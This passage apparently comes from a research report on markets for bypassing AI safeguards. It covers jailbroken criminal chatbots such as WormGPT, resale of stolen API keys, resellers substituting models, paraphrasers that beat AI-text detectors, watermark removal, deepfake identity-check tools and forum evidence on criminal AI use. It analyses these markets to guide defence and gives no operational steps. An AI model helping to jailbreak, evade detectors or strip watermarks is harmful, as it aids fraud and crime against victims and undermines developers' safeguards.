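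The voluntary commitments may not stop models from being cheap to break. A company can have good internal controls, such as clear responsibilities and regular audits, and still sell a model that is. The six companies also don't include Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Amazon, which make the open-weight models closest to the frontier. An earlier White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly also left out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

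Extending the rules to open-weight models would have drawbacks. People can run these models without sending private data to anyone, and can rely on them not to change. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. One critic, Papadatos, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. A minimum standard that required account monitoring would amount to a ban on open weights. A standard that required filtered training data and a worst-case test before release would still allow open weights, but it would work only if the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models adopted it too.

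## Bypass tools and stolen access on sale

People who can't jailbreak a hosted model and don't want to run an unlocked open-weight one can pay someone else for the same result. Some sellers rent out chatbots that answer harmful requests. Others resell stolen accounts for hosted models or sell programs that hide where a text, picture or face came from.

### The first services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of chatbots for criminals. Its title is short for a malicious application that runs on a language model. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine criminal markets and forums and found 25 that advertised such a chatbot, the earliest from April 2023. These came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots of this kind on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can set up a custom chatbot on top of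 an existing model. Free tools made up 93% of the 212 in the study.

The researchers tested the free chatbots by asking for malicious code, fraudulent e-mails and scam websites. They made each request three times and counted a chatbot if at least one answer was usable, so the 198 probably include some that failed most of the time.

They obtained working copies of nine of the 14 paid services.

| Service | Price in 2023 | What it ran on | Working in March 2024 |
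|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Yes |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | An older OpenAI model, according to the seller | No |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | An uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | Yes |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model | No |
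| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Apparently OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No |

None of these sellers seems to have trained a model from scratch. Customers of BadGPT paid $120 a month for a model that OpenAI let anyone use for free in ChatGPT. They were paying to get past its refusals, and perhaps to avoid using an account in their own name.

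The other five services cost between $80 and $199 a month. Lin and colleagues paid for three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and never received access. The seller of a fourth, DarkBERT, grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. All three services that offered a free trial were real, compared with six of the 11 that did not offer one. The numbers are small, but they fit the argument, made about older criminal markets, that buyers do better with goods they can try first.

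Five of the nine working services had stopped working by March 2024. OpenAI ended three of them, apparently unintentionally, when it retired two old models that January. The other two ended when their websites shut down. A service that depends on someone else's hosted model can therefore stop working even if the developer never discovers the bypass. Of the 25 advertisements, 24 were still online in March, so counting advertisements will overestimate the size of this market.

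### A name that outlived its product

The best known of these services was WormGPT, which a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer began selling on a hacking forum in mid-2023. According to Krebs on Security (2023), it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. The creator said testers would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI" and credited the service's quality to its training data. Licences cost between €500 and €5,000, although Lin and colleagues recorded a price of €109 a month.

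Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, which they valued at $28,325, or about $16,000 a month, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between July 20 and September 12, 2023. But the coins they list, about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, were worth only $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices, so one of the figures must be wrong. Even $16,000 a month is a third of what the developer of the Blackhole exploit kit reportedly earned. WormGPT's creator claimed about 200 paying customers in early August, which is hard to reconcile with 84 payments unless many people paid another way.

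Publicity attracted customers to WormGPT, but also journalists who identified its creator. The service began blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects, then closed in August. Payments continued into September, and the shop's website was still online in June 2024.

Other sellers soon took over the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two products that the security company Cato Networks examined in 2025. Both ran on existing models, one on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. xAI could cut off the seller using Grok, at least until the seller opened a new account, but Mistral could not withdraw Mixtral. Similar products typically cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and some sellers offered a private installation for €5,000.

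A brand normally gives buyers some assurance because its owner would lose money if the product were bad. Nobody can enforce ownership of the name WormGPT, so a seller can use its fame without having earned it and drop the name after cheating enough people. Paying annually is a poor bet for the same reason. A customer who pays €550 for a year instead of €100 a month saves money only if the service lasts at least six months, and five of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained in 2023 had closed by March 2024.

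### The market in 2026

*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey published in June by the security company Rapid7, describes much the same kind of product three years later. Most offerings are still thin layers over existing models, either jailbroken commercial services or altered open-weight models. Newer products called WormGPT share no code with the original. FraudGPT, another name from 2023, has also become a layer over other companies' models. Many smaller brands are short-lived, and Rapid7 calls some of them "scam-of-the-month" services, though others do what they promise.

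Basic access costs a few dozen dollars, and professional systems can cost thousands. Rapid7 treats these prices as rough because they change with every police action, fraud and relaunch. At the bottom of the market, many criminals use free tools or stolen accounts on ordinary AI services instead of buying a special product. At the top, customers pay for reliability and connections to other criminal tools, so the chatbot's name matters little.

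Security companies supply much of the evidence about this trade, and they sell more when customers are worried. Rapid7 sells protection against the attacks it describes. Okta, which has studied the resale of AI accounts, sells login security, and Google's report on stolen access links to its consultants. Their evidence is still worth considering because they see incidents that nobody else can. Rapid7 found that many products are frauds and that, contrary to expectations, criminals have not embraced fully autonomous hacking. These findings are more convincing than its warnings because they give customers less reason to buy.

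Academic researchers have less reason to exaggerate the threat. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public code sites for programs that turn an AI product's free allowance into a general-purpose service for other software. They found 513 such projects, drawing on 64 AI services, and 93% of them dated from 2026. Some older projects may have disappeared before the search, which would exaggerate the growth. But even if half of all pre-2026 projects had disappeared, 2026 would still account for 87% of the total.

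These projects get around limits on who may use a model and how much, but they don't by themselves stop it from refusing harmful requests. Many users probably just want free help with programming. The software would still help someone who sells jailbroken answers, because it provides model access they would otherwise have to buy.

### When anyone can build one

A chatbot that passes its users' messages to an existing model is a simple program, and an AI agent can write most of it in an afternoon. Suppose a seller pays r a month to run the business and a for each customer's use of the model. With k customers and a development cost of F, which the seller hopes to recover over L months, the lowest monthly price that covers all costs is

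a + r/k + F/(kL).

A hypothetical seller has 20 customers and pays $100 a month in running costs, plus $5 a month for each customer's use of the model. If development costs $20,000 and the service lasts a year, the seller has to charge each customer about $93 a month to break even. If development takes an afternoon and costs $200, the break-even price is about $11, and competition should push prices towards that.

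Prices haven't fallen that far. The typical €60 to €100 a month in 2025 was only somewhat lower than the $65 to $199 that sellers asked in 2023. Buyers may pay more for sellers with a record of delivering, and some may overpay because they don't know how easy the product is to make. Fraudulent sellers have no costs to cover, so falling costs give them no reason to cut prices.

Buyers who know a little more can avoid paying. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums by searching for the names of altered open-weight models. In many of them, skilled members taught others to set up such a model on their own computers instead of renting a commercial product. One member gave away a program called DarkGPT, a name that Lin and colleagues had also found on a paid service.

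A few projects get most of the attention. Of the 513 projects that Hou and colleagues found, the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars, which are public bookmarks for projects users like. The ten most actively maintained accounted for 41.5% of the later changes to the code. AI can produce another copy of a program almost for free, but users still have to find it and believe that somebody will repair it when the model's owner changes something.

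Sellers who help malware avoid antivirus software face a similar problem, and they have had longer to deal with it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examined 2,949 posts about this trade, written between 2020 and 2025 on one criminal forum. Automated jobs were cheap, custom work was priced higher, and some work was salaried. The market depended on a small group of well-connected members, many of whom seemed to act as brokers trusted by both sides. Traders also relied on deposits, guarantors and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received the goods. Better coding tools don't provide these arrangements, which depend on years of trading.

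Access to a good model can be even scarcer. In the example above, each customer used $5 worth of a model. Someone running an agent all month might use $600 worth, which would raise the lowest price that covers costs to $606, including less than a dollar for development. A rival who gets the same access for $60 can charge $66. Once customers want heavy use of a leading model, the best way to undercut other sellers is to get cheaper access, which criminals can do by stealing it.

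### Stolen accounts and keys

A developer who builds a product on a hosted model usually gets an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify the developer's software and bill the developer. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the developer's expense. People in the trade call this LLMjacking, after LLM, short for large language model. The security company Sysdig dates the first known cases to May 2024 and says a market in stolen access has grown up since then.

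*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations lost as much as $1 million before they cut off the thief. These are the worst cases, and Google hasn't published an average. The investigators also noticed that some criminals steal the access while others pool and resell it, much as separate groups supplied the software and the web traffic for exploit kits.

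The discounts are large enough to suggest that many sellers pay little or nothing for what they sell.

| Offer | Price or discount |
|---|---|
| Access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on criminal markets | Up to 97% off |
| Resold access in Okta's study | 70% to 90% off in some cases |
| One "unlimited" plan | About $60 a month |

The 97% figure comes from Google's researchers, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. The Okta figures come from *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026). *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports the $60 plan, which it says Google believes runs on stolen keys.

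The victim loses much more than the thief earns. If a thief charges $60 a month to customers who each use $600 worth of a model, the victim loses $10 for every dollar the thief earns. Stealing $1 million worth of access would then bring in $100,000, or less if some of it went unsold.

Criminals also collect free trials and promotional credits. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* notes that Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000, and describes how sellers pool credits from many fake registrations. One reseller, whose misconfigured website exposed its records, had nearly 900 active users. An AI video company that offered free trials received more than 105,000 attempts to open accounts in a month from only 251 internet addresses. Okta's figure doesn't show how many of these attempts succeeded. Cheap software helps directly with this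 kind of fraud, since filling in forms is easy to automate.

Criminals who use stolen logins don't have to open new accounts. Okta analysed data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that were still valid. A token is a small file that keeps a user signed in, so a thief who has one may not need a password or a second security code. Many of these tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, and Okta warns that the totals don't measure how often criminals break into each company's AI services.

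Some sellers offer better customer service than the AI companies. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* mentions support at all hours, money-back guarantees and discounts for bulk orders. Others promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the account. In the earlier example of a search for a jailbreak, the attacker went through 35 accounts at a total cost of $700. With free replacements, the attacker would pay only $20 for the first account, and the seller would bear the other $680. Few sellers would keep replacing accounts at that rate, but for a customer who loses one or two a month, the guarantee removes most of the financial cost of a ban.

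Stolen access leaves a hosted model's safeguards in place, so a buyer with a harmful request may also need a jailbreak. But any investigation leads first to the owner of the stolen account, and the buyer can spend the savings on more attempts. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found a seller using stolen keys to power an autonomous hacking tool, so stolen access and the tool are already sold together.

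Google's chief analyst argues that this gives attackers a cost advantage, because they get the same AI as defenders at a discount. That is true of the price per token, but the supply is limited by how many keys attackers can steal and how long the owners take to notice. A large technology company paying full price can still run far more AI than a criminal group with a stolen key.

### Paying for one model and getting another

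Buyers of resold access can't easily tell which model answers them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial resellers whose services had appeared in 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and some other companies don't offer their models. This is a grey market more than a criminal one, but buyers in both have trouble checking what they get.

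The researchers tested 24 model connections sold by three of the resellers. They compared the answers with those of the official models, using a method that recognises a model by its style of response. Eleven of the 24 failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. The method is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence that another model was substituted, but not proof. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

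A reseller can make more money by secretly supplying a weak model in place of the leading one it advertises. Suppose a month's use of the leading model costs the reseller $30 and the same use of the weak one costs $3. At a price of $40, an honest reseller makes $10 and a dishonest one makes $37. The dishonest reseller can also cut the price to $25, which the honest one can't match. A very low price may mean that the access is stolen, that the model is a weak one, or both. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* points out that a reseller can also read everything its customers write, and has a reason to keep it, because AI developers' competitors can use the exchanges to train their own models.

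Resellers who fraudulently substitute a much weaker model for the most capable one could accidentally protect the public, because their customers have less chance of succeeding at a difficult task. But the weaker model may also refuse fewer requests. In Zhang and colleagues' safety tests, the resellers' answers ranged from slightly less harmful than the official model's to nearly twice as harmful.

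Eleven of the 17 resellers ran on free software made for redistributing model access, which made them as easy to set up as the chatbots. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished. A customer who has paid for a month has little chance of a refund if the reseller disappears.

### Rewording text and removing marks

Students and other writers who want to hide their use of AI can buy programs that reword text until detectors no longer flag it. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays, added an AI detector in April 2023, and by May companies were selling programs designed to defeat such detectors. Sellers had little to develop because ordinary paraphrasing programs were already available. Subscriptions commonly cost about $10 to $30 a month.

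Rewording worked very well against the detectors of the time. Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model for a 2023 study, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*. Before rewording, a detector called DetectGPT caught 70.3% of AI-written passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Afterwards it caught 4.6%. These figures don't show how well commercial services work today, because the researchers tested their own model and detectors have changed since.

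The same study tested a defence that rewording didn't easily defeat. The developer keeps a copy of everything its model writes and searches the copies for passages with a similar meaning. This caught between 80% and 97% of the reworded text with the same rate of false alarms. Only the company that runs the model can do this, so it offers no protection against text from a downloaded model. The company also has to store its users' conversations.

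Visible marks on pictures and videos are even easier to defeat. OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app on September 30, 2025, with a moving logo on each video. A week later, the news site 404 Media reported that websites for removing the logo were already common, and many were free. Removing the logo is enough to mislead a casual viewer, although OpenAI said it could still trace videos through other records.

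Invisible watermarks take more work to remove. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested a general method of removing them from images. The most resistant watermark in the study was still detectable in at most 43% of the altered images. Each image needed up to about five minutes on a data-centre processor, which costs about 17 cents at $2 an hour. That cost is negligible for someone spreading one fake photograph, but removing watermarks from 10,000 images would cost up to about $1,700 a day if done daily, so even a breakable watermark could discourage misuse in bulk.

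A free remover also shifts the cost of a watermark to the developer, who has to mark every output and maintain a detector. Only the few users with something to hide have to remove the mark, and they can do it for free. Cheap coding can reduce the cost of building a remover, but it can't do much to lower the Waterloo method's running cost for computing.

### Faces and documents for identity checks

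The identity checks that banks and other companies make when someone opens an account have created a separate market for ways to get through them. The products Rapid7 lists are face swaps, cloned voices, false selfies, altered documents and complete packages. Buyers use the resulting accounts for purposes such as money laundering, romance scams and resale.

In February 2024, 404 Media described a website that sold realistic pictures of identity documents for $15 and claimed to make them with AI. One of its reporters used such a picture to pass the identity check of a cryptocurrency exchange. That October, Cato Networks reported on a tool that also produced false video for face checks and cost $629 a year. Each case shows that the product could work at least once, but neither report includes a success rate. A seller who advertises one has an incentive to inflate it.

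These products were on sale before AI developers began to rely much on identity checks. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges had been checking customers remotely for years, and criminals had a strong financial reason to get past those checks. When OpenAI announced its programme for vetted security workers in 2026, the tools that might defeat its government ID check were already at least two years old. A developer that hires the same kind of checking service as a bank benefits from the bank's experience but also faces the criminals who already target banks' checks.

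The prices suggest an identity check still does some good. A $15 picture does little against a company that also asks for a live selfie. Someone who pays $629 a year and opens 35 accounts pays about $18 for each, before counting failed attempts and phone numbers. That is close to the $20 per account assumed in the earlier example, and far more than the few cents an unchecked account might cost. Stealing an account whose real owner has passed the check may be cheaper than faking a person, so login security matters as much as the check itself.

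### Why many sellers don't hide

Many of these products have legitimate uses, or at least uses that sellers can present as legitimate. People reword their own writing because they fear a detector will wrongly accuse them. Film-makers swap faces, and photographers remove marks from pictures they own. Security researchers want models that will discuss attacks. After the bad publicity, WormGPT's advertisements called it "Privacy Focused", although its creator was still telling forum members it could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

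Breaking a company's rules is also different from breaking the law. Hou and colleagues could examine the terms of 62 AI services, 58 of which prohibited at least one of the practices that the 513 projects relied on. The projects' creators nevertheless posted them on a public website under their usernames. An AI company can close accounts or send legal threats, but a programmer who shares free code may not expect either.

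Selling openly also makes it easier to win customers' trust because, as with game cheats, sellers can take credit cards, appear in search results and collect public reviews. Some sellers of openly criminal chatbots got part of this benefit by using mainstream companies. Lin and colleagues found that one service hosted its storefront with an ordinary web company, while another ran its free demonstration on Poe for at least eight months despite the site's rules. Sellers of false identities can less easily claim a legitimate purpose, and they advertise mostly on criminal forums and private messaging channels.

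However, defenders can study tools that are sold openly. A company that makes detectors can subscribe to a rewording service for $20, run thousands of essays through it and train its detector on the results. In August 2025, Turnitin released an update to detect text altered by such services, more than two years after the services first went on sale.

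## Whether cheap coding has changed what criminals do

People buy bypass tools out of curiosity as well as for crime, so a busy market in them doesn't prove that AI has made criminals more dangerous. Two other sources offer stronger evidence, but their findings conflict. Academics who read criminal forums have found that AI changed little for most of the people there. AI companies and security firms, which investigate individual attacks, describe lone criminals doing work that used to take a team.

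### Reading the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025.

Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 to cover the range of topics. An AI model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because conversations about coding with AI made up less than 3% of the collection, and reading only those would have missed more common uses, such as filling spam websites with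 text.

The team later extended the collection to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read another 575. The AI model had picked 548 of these, so the evidence on 2026 is more limited and over-represents people who were already discussing AI coding. However, the number of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports the team's view that use of AI for coding spread then.

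### Little help for beginners

Up to the end of 2025, beginners got little out of AI coding tools. They could already buy ready-made scripts on the forums or get them for free. A script that other people have tested is more useful to a beginner than new code from a chatbot, which the beginner can't diagnose if it fails. Forum members also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot didn't replace.

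Experienced programmers used AI to save time on routine work such as looking up error messages, often in their legitimate jobs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using it to discover a new software flaw or to make malware much better. They argue that programming was never the main obstacle for most cybercrime businesses, which depend more on administration, finding customers and turning the proceeds into cash. Cashing out brought in 93% of the revenue on the older anonymous markets, which is consistent with this.

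AI use spread fastest in schemes that repeatedly earn small sums, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. One such scheme typically earned a few hundred dollars a week. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Operators of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots.

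From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, much as ordinary software companies did. They used it mostly for generic parts of their projects. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Many members reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. People would announce projects they had finished with AI, then complain that they couldn't make money from them. Some fraudsters were supplementing their income with low-paid manual work.

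This fits the break-even model, in which customers get most of the benefit of cheap development. They may be able to attack more victims for the same money. The forum threads show that prices fell, but not whether buyers did more harm as a result.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

After late 2024, forum members found it increasingly hard to get working jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots. The ones they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. In 2026 people were still sharing jailbreaks, but the methods had become more elaborate. Some people had turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working indefinitely, but complained that these models were slower and less capable.

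Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough trouble and expense to hinder large-scale misuse, even though a determined person can get around them. Because they are sharp critics of the AI industry, this conclusion is more convincing than the same claim from a developer. They acknowledge that it may seem surprising in a critical paper.

The forum reports also give a rough idea of how long developers take to patch a jailbreak, which the safeguard tests left out. The hypothetical seller who clears $400 a week would need about five days to recover $278, FAR.AI's average cost of finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the jailbreak lasted only "a few days", the seller might not recover that cost. But jailbreaks discussed on open forums are the easiest for developers to find, so ones that sellers keep private may last much longer.

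Safeguards matter less for the most common use the team observed. A request to fix an ordinary programming error looks the same whether the program is used for a shop or for fraud, so the user doesn't need a jailbreak. Stronger refusals would do little to stop criminals from getting this kind of help.

### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of bypass services that create fake nude pictures of real people could indicate how well safeguards work. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a picture or $75 for 90. Customers paid because getting such a picture from a mainstream image generator took skill or effort. In early 2026, users of xAI's Grok could create sexualised images of real people without any special skill. When a mainstream product allows this, few people have a reason to pay a specialist, and the price should fall towards zero.

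The same reasoning could apply to jailbreaks and other bypass tools. The study of game cheats supports this, since cheats cost more for games with better protection. But cheap coding can lower the price of a bypass even if the safeguard hasn't become weaker.

In an earlier example, a chatbot seller with 20 customers had to charge each of them about $93 a month when development cost $20,000 and the service lasted a year. Suppose AI cuts the development cost to $2,000, but the model's developer now blocks each version within a month. The seller would then have to charge each customer $110 a month. The price rises by less than a fifth because cheaper development offsets most of the effect of the service being blocked 12 times faster.

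Cheaper attack tools lower the price of bypassing AI safeguards and better safeguards raise it, so the price is a poor measure of safeguards alone. Researchers could isolate the effect of safeguards by comparing the prices of similar bypass services for several models in the same month, since cheaper coding should lower all of those prices by about the same amount.

Researchers would also have to buy the services and test them, because the price of a fraudulent service can't be used to measure a safeguard. Three of the criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues paid for in 2023 never arrived. Services that run on stolen API keys can also become cheaper when thieves find a large supply of keys, even if the model refuses harmful requests just as often.

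### Criminals who seem to depend on AI

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude to develop several versions of a ransomware program and sold them on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 each. The seller made the first offer that January. Anthropic judged that the seller depended on AI to produce working malware. If so, AI had enabled someone without the necessary skills to create a product for sale, which Hughes and colleagues did not find among beginners.

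A case from spring 2026 suggests that AI can also replace staff. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and also built a search service with tens of millions of stolen records that let people look up supporters of a political movement by name. The month-long campaign ran on stolen API keys.

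The activist may already have had some technical skill. The campaign used a custom scanning program and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software on at least four sites. Someone with no technical knowledge might not have known what to ask for. The case is therefore stronger evidence that one capable person can now do a team's work than that anyone can.

IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (October 2026) reports a newer case, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. Its headline gives the cost as $50. If that was the AI bill for the whole campaign, each site cost less than 50 cents. If it was the bill for one site, 100 sites cost about $5,000. Either total is small compared with a team's wages, though it leaves out the hacker's own time.

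Anthropic argues that AI makes attacks cheaper while leaving the possible payoff much the same, so more targets become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone had predicted this for small firms. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that in November 2026 Google's investigators described an AI system that exploited already-patched flaws without human input. Organisations that install updates late are most at risk from such a system.

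In the hacking cases Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers got help from its hosted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models despite the safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. Those models' extra safeguards may have turned attackers away, but Fable was on general release for only about two of the nine months, and few people had access to Mythos.

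### Why the two pictures differ

Open forums attract hobbyists, small-time fraudsters and people who want an audience. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data leaves out closed groups and larger operations. It also leaves out governments. One espionage group in Anthropic's report, which the company links to Russia, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group used cheap coding directly to undo defenders' work, and it had no reason to discuss this on a public forum.

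Successful criminals may stay quiet. One forum member said the few people who make good money from such schemes don't want to draw attention to themselves. But Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving criminals a large advantage, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it, and they found almost none.

This argument is reasonable, but the researchers' own data suggests an exception. Discussion of AI-written spam articles peaked early and then declined, and the researchers think this may be because the method had started to work and people no longer needed to talk about it. Less discussion can therefore mean that a method has succeeded or that it has failed. There is also less to sell when the necessary software is free, and Anthropic found that several attackers had used publicly available programs for running AI agents.

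Selecting threads by searching for AI-related words could also hide some AI use, since the search will usually miss a sales thread that never mentions AI. A ransomware seller who relies on Claude has no need to tell customers, who might take it as a sign of poor quality. Anthropic could identify one such seller because it could see the account used to write the code.

Companies choose which cases to publish, so their reports may not show typical misuse. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. A company also sees only what people do with its own products. Investigators who don't run the model may be unsure whether the attacker used AI at all.

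In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu had to infer AI's role from the attacker's timing. When a command failed, the attacker tried a new version 40 to 101 seconds later, even if it was a complete rewrite. A person would probably have needed longer for the larger changes. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person was choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries. Baciu couldn't identify the model or rule out that someone was copying text to and from a chatbot by hand.

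A hypothetical example shows how both pictures could be accurate. Suppose 10,000 criminals each attack two victims a year, for a total of 20,000 victims. AI then enables 100 of them to attack 40 victims each, while the rest continue as before. The total rises by 19%, to 23,800, although 99% of the criminals have changed nothing. A researcher who read posts by 500 criminals chosen at random would expect to find about five of the 100, and would find none if those five never posted. A company that published its most striking cases would write only about the 100.

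### Many malicious files, few seen in use

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), the security firm Palo Alto Networks collected 405 malicious files with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' computers. The rest were mostly demonstrations, security tests and ordinary malware that used an AI brand as bait. Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, all built within six days in January 2025, so AI may have helped the developer produce new versions quickly.

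The 3% figure probably understates AI's role today. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before AI coding became common on the forums. The researchers also searched for exact copies of known files, but AI makes it easy to write a different file for every attack.

SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 intrusion in which the attacker ran an AI-written script to map the victim's network. The script was a one-off, so a search for known files would have missed it. The attacker otherwise used ordinary methods, including a stolen password and standard cloud tools for removing data. This case fits the Cambridge account, in which criminals use AI for routine tasks within familiar kinds of crime.

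The security company Arctic Wolf searched more widely and found 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement between February 2025 and February 2026. Conventional antivirus software had not flagged 39% of them when the company collected them. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% to known groups or targeted attacks, and it attributes most of the rest to unknown or less skilled authors. It concludes that AI has made malware easier to produce.

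That conclusion is plausible, but an unknown author may still be skilled, and one person with an AI agent could produce hundreds of files. Some of the files failed as soon as they ran because they relied on a component the AI had made up. Neither company's count measures how many people lost money.

### What would settle it

Victims are a poor source on whether criminals used AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims said attackers had used AI. Most victims have less evidence than Baciu, who examined individual commands and still couldn't be certain.

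Counts of attacks come closer to measuring harm. The security company NCC Group recorded 749 ransomware incidents worldwide in May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026). But arrests, better backups or victims' refusal to pay could change that number as easily as AI could. Ransom demands don't measure losses either, because victims may not pay them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used a coding agent against at least 17 organisations and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from victims.

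The effect of cheap coding on crime may also not have arrived yet. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports a forecast by Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI that AI will make ransomware more dangerous and profitable within a year. If McArdle is right, the striking cases are early examples of a change that has not yet reached most criminals.

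Total harm can be divided into three parts:

harm = active criminals × victims per criminal × average loss per victim.

If AI replaces skill, the number of active criminals should rise, and more of them should be people who couldn't have carried out the crime alone. If it mainly saves skilled people time, the number of victims per criminal should rise instead. If coding was never the main obstacle, both numbers could stay nearly level even if every criminal uses AI.

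Firms that investigate attacks could test these predictions by drawing a random sample from all their cases, including routine ones. For each case, they would record what AI did, how many people took part and what the victim lost. They could use Baciu's distinction between malware written by AI, tools that people build with AI's help, and attacks in which AI chooses and runs the commands. If AI ran 5% of attacks in a sample of 1,000, the 95% interval would be about 3.7% to 6.4%, narrow enough to detect a doubling the next year. Police interviews and seized computers could show what the criminals could do without AI.

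The investigators should also record how the criminal got access to the model. A jailbreak, a stolen key and an unlocked open-weight model each point to a different weakness. A criminal who used an ordinary account and asked only for generic code may not have bypassed any safeguards.

AI companies could check whether a person's product keeps improving after they ban that person, if he or she seems to depend on their model. Others would find this test hard to run. If the ransomware seller stopped releasing new versions after losing access to Claude, that would be good evidence that AI had supplied the missing skill. If new versions kept appearing, the seller would have either switched to another model or known more about programming than Anthropic thought.

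## What happened when defenders raised other costs

Cheaper code does little to reduce the running costs in the break-even model, such as payment handling, accounts, a website that customers can find and the risk of arrest. Police forces, banks and technology companies have tried to raise such costs in several criminal trades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Measures that worked ten years ago may not work now, so each one must also be judged by whether it would become cheaper to defeat if coding became ten times cheaper.

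### The banks behind spam

The best evidence on payments comes from e-mail spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and worked out which sales operation ran each one. They then bought medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software from the main operations, and their card issuer identified the banks that received the money. Payments for the 76 purchases they could trace went to only 13 banks, and three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That share is weighted by the volume of spam, so it may not match the share of sales.

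Sellers could quickly and cheaply replace most of what they used. A new domain name could cost less than $1, and a thousand hacked computers, any of which could host a site, cost between $5 and $200. But Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find a payment provider that would open an account in under five days. They kept buying from sellers for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared in their purchases.

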